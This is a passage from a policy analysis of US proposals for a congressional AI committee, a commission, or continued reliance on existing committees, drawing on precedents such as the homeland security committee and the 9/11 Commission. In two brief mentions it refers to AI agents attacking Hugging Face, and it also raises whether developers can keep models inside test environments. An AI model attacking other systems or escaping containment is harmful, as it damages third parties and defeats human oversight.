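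It is less clear whether Van Hollen's committee would report the bills it developed. If it only drafted them, the chairs of the existing committees could rewrite or ignore its work. They would probably prefer that arrangement, and Van Hollen needed votes from some of them.

The Center for American Progress proposed a joint select committee with a much narrower purpose. Its article, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, addresses automated AI research and development, the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The Center considers the danger large and urgent enough to justify decisive action by Congress.

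Members could learn a narrow subject fairly quickly, and a committee that left copyright, jobs and electricity prices alone would threaten the jurisdiction of fewer committee chairs. But the evidence would be especially hard to get, because companies would be using AI for research inside their own laboratories, often with unreleased models. A committee would need to know how much of the work the models were doing and whether people still checked it, and public hearings alone are unlikely to establish either.

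Congress has used joint select committees to force decisions on difficult subjects, with poor results. In 2011 it gave the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction twelve members, six from each party, and about three and a half months to agree on a plan. A plan with seven votes would have gone to both chambers for a quick vote without amendments. The members could not agree, and automatic spending cuts followed. In 2018 Congress created two more joint select committees, one on pensions and one on its own budget process. Each needed a majority of each party's members to recommend anything, and neither produced a bill.

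These committees dealt with money, on which the parties had firm positions. Opinion on automated AI research may still be less settled, so a joint select committee could do better. But the precedents show that a deadline and a guaranteed vote are not enough to produce an agreement.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan made the most ambitious proposal. On 7 December she called for a joint committee "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s (Slotkin, 2026). Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, so she presumably meant that the committee could report bills to both, as the atomic energy committee did. She described the committee as the first step towards "real guardrails" on AI.

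Popli reports that in the interview in which she proposed the committee, Slotkin also called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. A legislator could support the committee while opposing a pause, but announcing them together may make this harder, because opponents of a pause could see the committee as a way to impose one. A committee whose founders had already decided to stop a technology could also lose credibility as an investigator, particularly if it recruited only members who agreed with them. The atomic energy committee had the opposite bias, towards expanding the technology it oversaw.

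### What the proposals leave open

The four design questions bring out how much the sponsors still have to decide.

| Proposal | Powers | Secret information | Technical staff | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luján: Senate select committee | To coordinate AI policy; no further powers in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Gallego: Senate select committee | Hearings, subpoenas and legislative recommendations | Not specified | Not specified | Starts with the new Congress; no end date specified |
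| Hickenlooper: Senate select committee | "Power", otherwise unspecified | Not specified | "Resources", otherwise unspecified | Not specified |
| Van Hollen: joint committee | To develop legislation; power to report bills not specified | Not specified | A revived Office of Technology Assessment, serving all of Congress | Not specified |
| Center for American Progress: joint select committee | To act on automated AI research; no further powers in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
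| Slotkin: joint committee | To write laws and oversee the industry | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though the committee she wants to copy was permanent |

Some of these gaps are normal for a letter or a short announcement, since sponsors often leave details out while they look for support. The gap on secret information is more serious because a committee's founders may not be able to fill it later on their own. The Senate can create a select committee and give it subpoena power by resolution, but only a law can make companies report to the committee regularly or require the executive to keep it informed. The Senate intelligence committee began in 1976 with the same limits.

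A joint committee could also have trouble enforcing subpoenas against reluctant companies. The 1978 law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena applies to the Senate's own standing, select and special committees, and does not mention joint ones. Unless Congress amended it, a joint committee might have to rely on a contempt referral or on a lawsuit whose basis the company could dispute. Gallego's more modest committee could therefore be better equipped for an inquiry like the one into Backpage.

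The sponsors would also need 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibustered the resolution. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so even a select committee would need some Republican support in that case. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement, which should be easier to get while Democrats control both chambers. If Congress created the committee by statute, President Trump could veto it, and so far he has preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies.

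A Senate select committee with no duty to inform is therefore the easiest version to create, although it would have the least access to information. Its supporters could start with that and seek a law later, but the Senate might consider the matter settled and never return to it.

### Objections from other senators

Hickenlooper's letter drew attention to a disagreement among Democrats. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that they are debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

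Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, said that moving AI out of the existing committees "makes no sense". He has an interest in the outcome, since his committee handles technical standards and consumer protection and stands to lose much of that work, but his objection has some merit. Van Hollen, for example, has urged the Federal Aviation Administration to pause an AI tool for managing air traffic until it has done more testing. Senators who already oversee aviation know how controllers work and what happens when their equipment fails, while an AI committee would have to learn this from the beginning. The same is true of AI in banks, hospitals and weapons.

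This argument is much weaker for the companies that train frontier models. Knowledge of aviation or banking would not help much in judging whether a developer can keep a model inside its test environment. A new committee could oversee the developers and leave most uses of AI to the committees that already handle them. None of the sponsors has described such a division in any detail, though the Center for American Progress comes close by focusing on how companies build new models.

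Jurisdiction is particularly sensitive in the Senate because a whole bill normally goes to the committee with the strongest claim to it, whereas the House can send the same bill to several committees. A Senate chair who lost AI to a new committee could therefore lose control of entire bills, which gives existing chairs a strong reason to resist even a small change in the rules.

Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, asked for specifics. His request was fair, as the table suggests. A senator cannot tell whether a select committee would be useful without knowing, for instance, whether it could report bills or how many people it could hire. The sponsors can reply that they have to negotiate these details with the leaders and the other chairs, and that publishing a full charter too early would give opponents something to attack. That is a reason to leave out minor details, but not the committee's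 powers, which are the main thing senators would be voting on.

Some of the incoming Democratic chairs feared that a new committee would disrupt work they had already begun. Schumer's spokesperson told *Newsweek* that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with them so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. A dispute over jurisdiction in the first weeks of the new Congress could easily delay those bills. Choosing members, hiring staff and obtaining security clearances would also take time. Supporters could avoid some disruption by leaving bills already under way with their present committees and giving the new committee only later ones. But if Congress passed a major AI law first, the existing committees would have a stronger claim to oversee it.

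### The House homeland security committee

The House had a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security by merging parts of 22 agencies, many of which already answered to different committees. In January 2003 the House set up a temporary select committee to oversee the new department. Its 50 members included the chairs of several standing committees that could lose jurisdiction if the select committee became permanent.

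The House also asked the select committee to study that question. Some chairs argued that their committees' jurisdictions should be left unchanged because their members and staff already knew the agencies. In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission instead recommended a single principal committee in each chamber, after finding that the department's leaders were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees.

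The House made the committee permanent in January 2005, but other committees kept much of the subject:

- Homeland Security received overall policy, the management of the department, and listed functions such as border, port and transportation security.
- Judiciary kept immigration policy.
- Ways and Means kept customs revenue.
- Transportation and Infrastructure kept the Coast Guard and the government's response to natural disasters.

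The new committee did not end the duplication. In 2013 a task force of former officials and other experts counted more than 100 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the department. The committee also struggled to pass a full authorisation bill, which is one of the basic jobs of a committee that oversees a department. In 2017, after the chairs of eight House committees signed an agreement on how to divide the work, the House passed a bill by 386 votes to 41, but the Senate did not pass it.

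Cruz's objection looks less worrying given this history, because the existing committees defended themselves well. An AI committee would be more likely to have too little jurisdiction than to take away the commerce committee's work. The chairs' fear of disruption also looks exaggerated, at least for a temporary committee, since the other committees carried on while the select committee worked. But the two-year trial gave its rivals time to organise, and some of them sat on the committee studying the question.

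Wyden's request looks even more reasonable in light of the 2005 rule, which listed the department's functions individually, with exceptions to several, such as "except immigration policy". Without that list, the House would have had to settle each jurisdictional dispute as a bill arrived. An AI committee's charter would need similar detail, and it would be harder to write because AI has no department of its own. The homeland security committee could claim jurisdiction over the management of one large organisation, whereas an AI committee would have to claim it over an activity, such as training and testing frontier models, and the boundary would move as more companies became able to do it.

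The committee has had some success. It wrote much of a 2006 port security law, built a permanent staff and has lasted more than twenty years. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, two committee members, one from each party, asked the company for a briefing. A committee with incomplete jurisdiction can still become useful, but this may take years, and it will have to spend some of that time arguing with neighbouring committees.

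### A commission instead of a committee

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a lawyer who formerly led the Markle Foundation, proposes that Congress begin with a bipartisan commission. Its members would come from government and the private sector, and they would work out how the government should respond to AI. Baird argues that the government's existing machinery does not fit the threat, as was also true at the end of the Cold War and in 2001, when Congress used commissions. She thinks Congress should take some measures right away, such as placing independent reviewers inside companies, rather than wait for the commission's report.

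A commission can include experts who do not have to run for office, and it can take on a question that no single committee is responsible for. Commissions can also be effective. Less than five months after the 9/11 Commission reported, Congress passed a law creating the position of director of national intelligence, one of the commission's main recommendations.

Speed is a weaker argument for a commission than Baird suggests. The 9/11 Commission took about 20 months from its creation to its report, and the commission on intelligence after the Cold War took about 17. If Congress created an AI commission in January 2027 and it worked at a similar pace, it would report between about June and September 2028. Congress could set a shorter deadline, but the commissioners would still need to find staff and get security clearances.

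Congress created an earlier AI commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018. It had 15 members and published a final report of more than 700 pages in 2021. Congress adopted a number of its recommendations through annual defence bills. The commission tried to keep its records and meetings closed until a federal court ruled that open-government laws applied to it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and the other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They brought knowledge that Congress lacked, but their companies stood to gain from some of the spending the commission recommended. A new public-private commission would have a worse conflict of interest, because it would consider rules for the companies themselves.

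Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties tried to create a second commission in 2023. Their bill called for 20 commissioners with backgrounds in computer science, civil society, industry, labour and government (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations*, 2023). Congress did not pass it, and Lieu later co-chaired the House task force.

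A commission would not replace a standing committee, because it closes once it has reported and cannot question companies about later events. It could still help to design a committee by settling the questions that Wyden and others have raised. The 9/11 Commission is a less encouraging precedent for this role. Congress quickly reorganised the intelligence agencies on the commission's advice, but adopted neither of its main proposals for reorganising the intelligence committees. Legislators seem more willing to accept outsiders' advice about the executive than about their own powers.

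### Relying on the existing committees

Schumer would instead leave the work to the existing committees. He took the same approach in 2024, when Sprunt (2024) reported that the Senate would not pursue one comprehensive AI package.

These committees have a large head start because they already have staff, subpoena power and the authority to report bills. They can begin on the first day of the new Congress without a vote on jurisdiction. Some have plans ready. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is before two House committees. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing many more bills on AI systems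 and data centres.

Republicans have shown interest too. In September John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, asked congressional leaders to quickly schedule hearings with AI executives, according to Deseret News' *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026). Members have also formed a bipartisan caucus on AI, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports. A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or report bills, but it could help members from different committees find allies. The magazine also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of respondents wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, so the members would have public support.

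Critics can reasonably point out that the existing committees have had several years to act, but the delay is weak evidence for a new committee. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between the parties on an AI safety bill had stalled by late September, and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce one before the election. If the parties disagree about what the law should require, their members on an AI committee would disagree too, as members of the joint select committees of 2011 and 2018 did.

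The case for a new committee is stronger for oversight than for legislation. After the attack on Hugging Face, several members of Congress questioned OpenAI separately, but no committee issued a subpoena. Democrats were in the minority and could not have issued one by themselves. From January they will chair the committees that can, and the first time a company refuses their requests, the outcome will show how much the existing committees can do.
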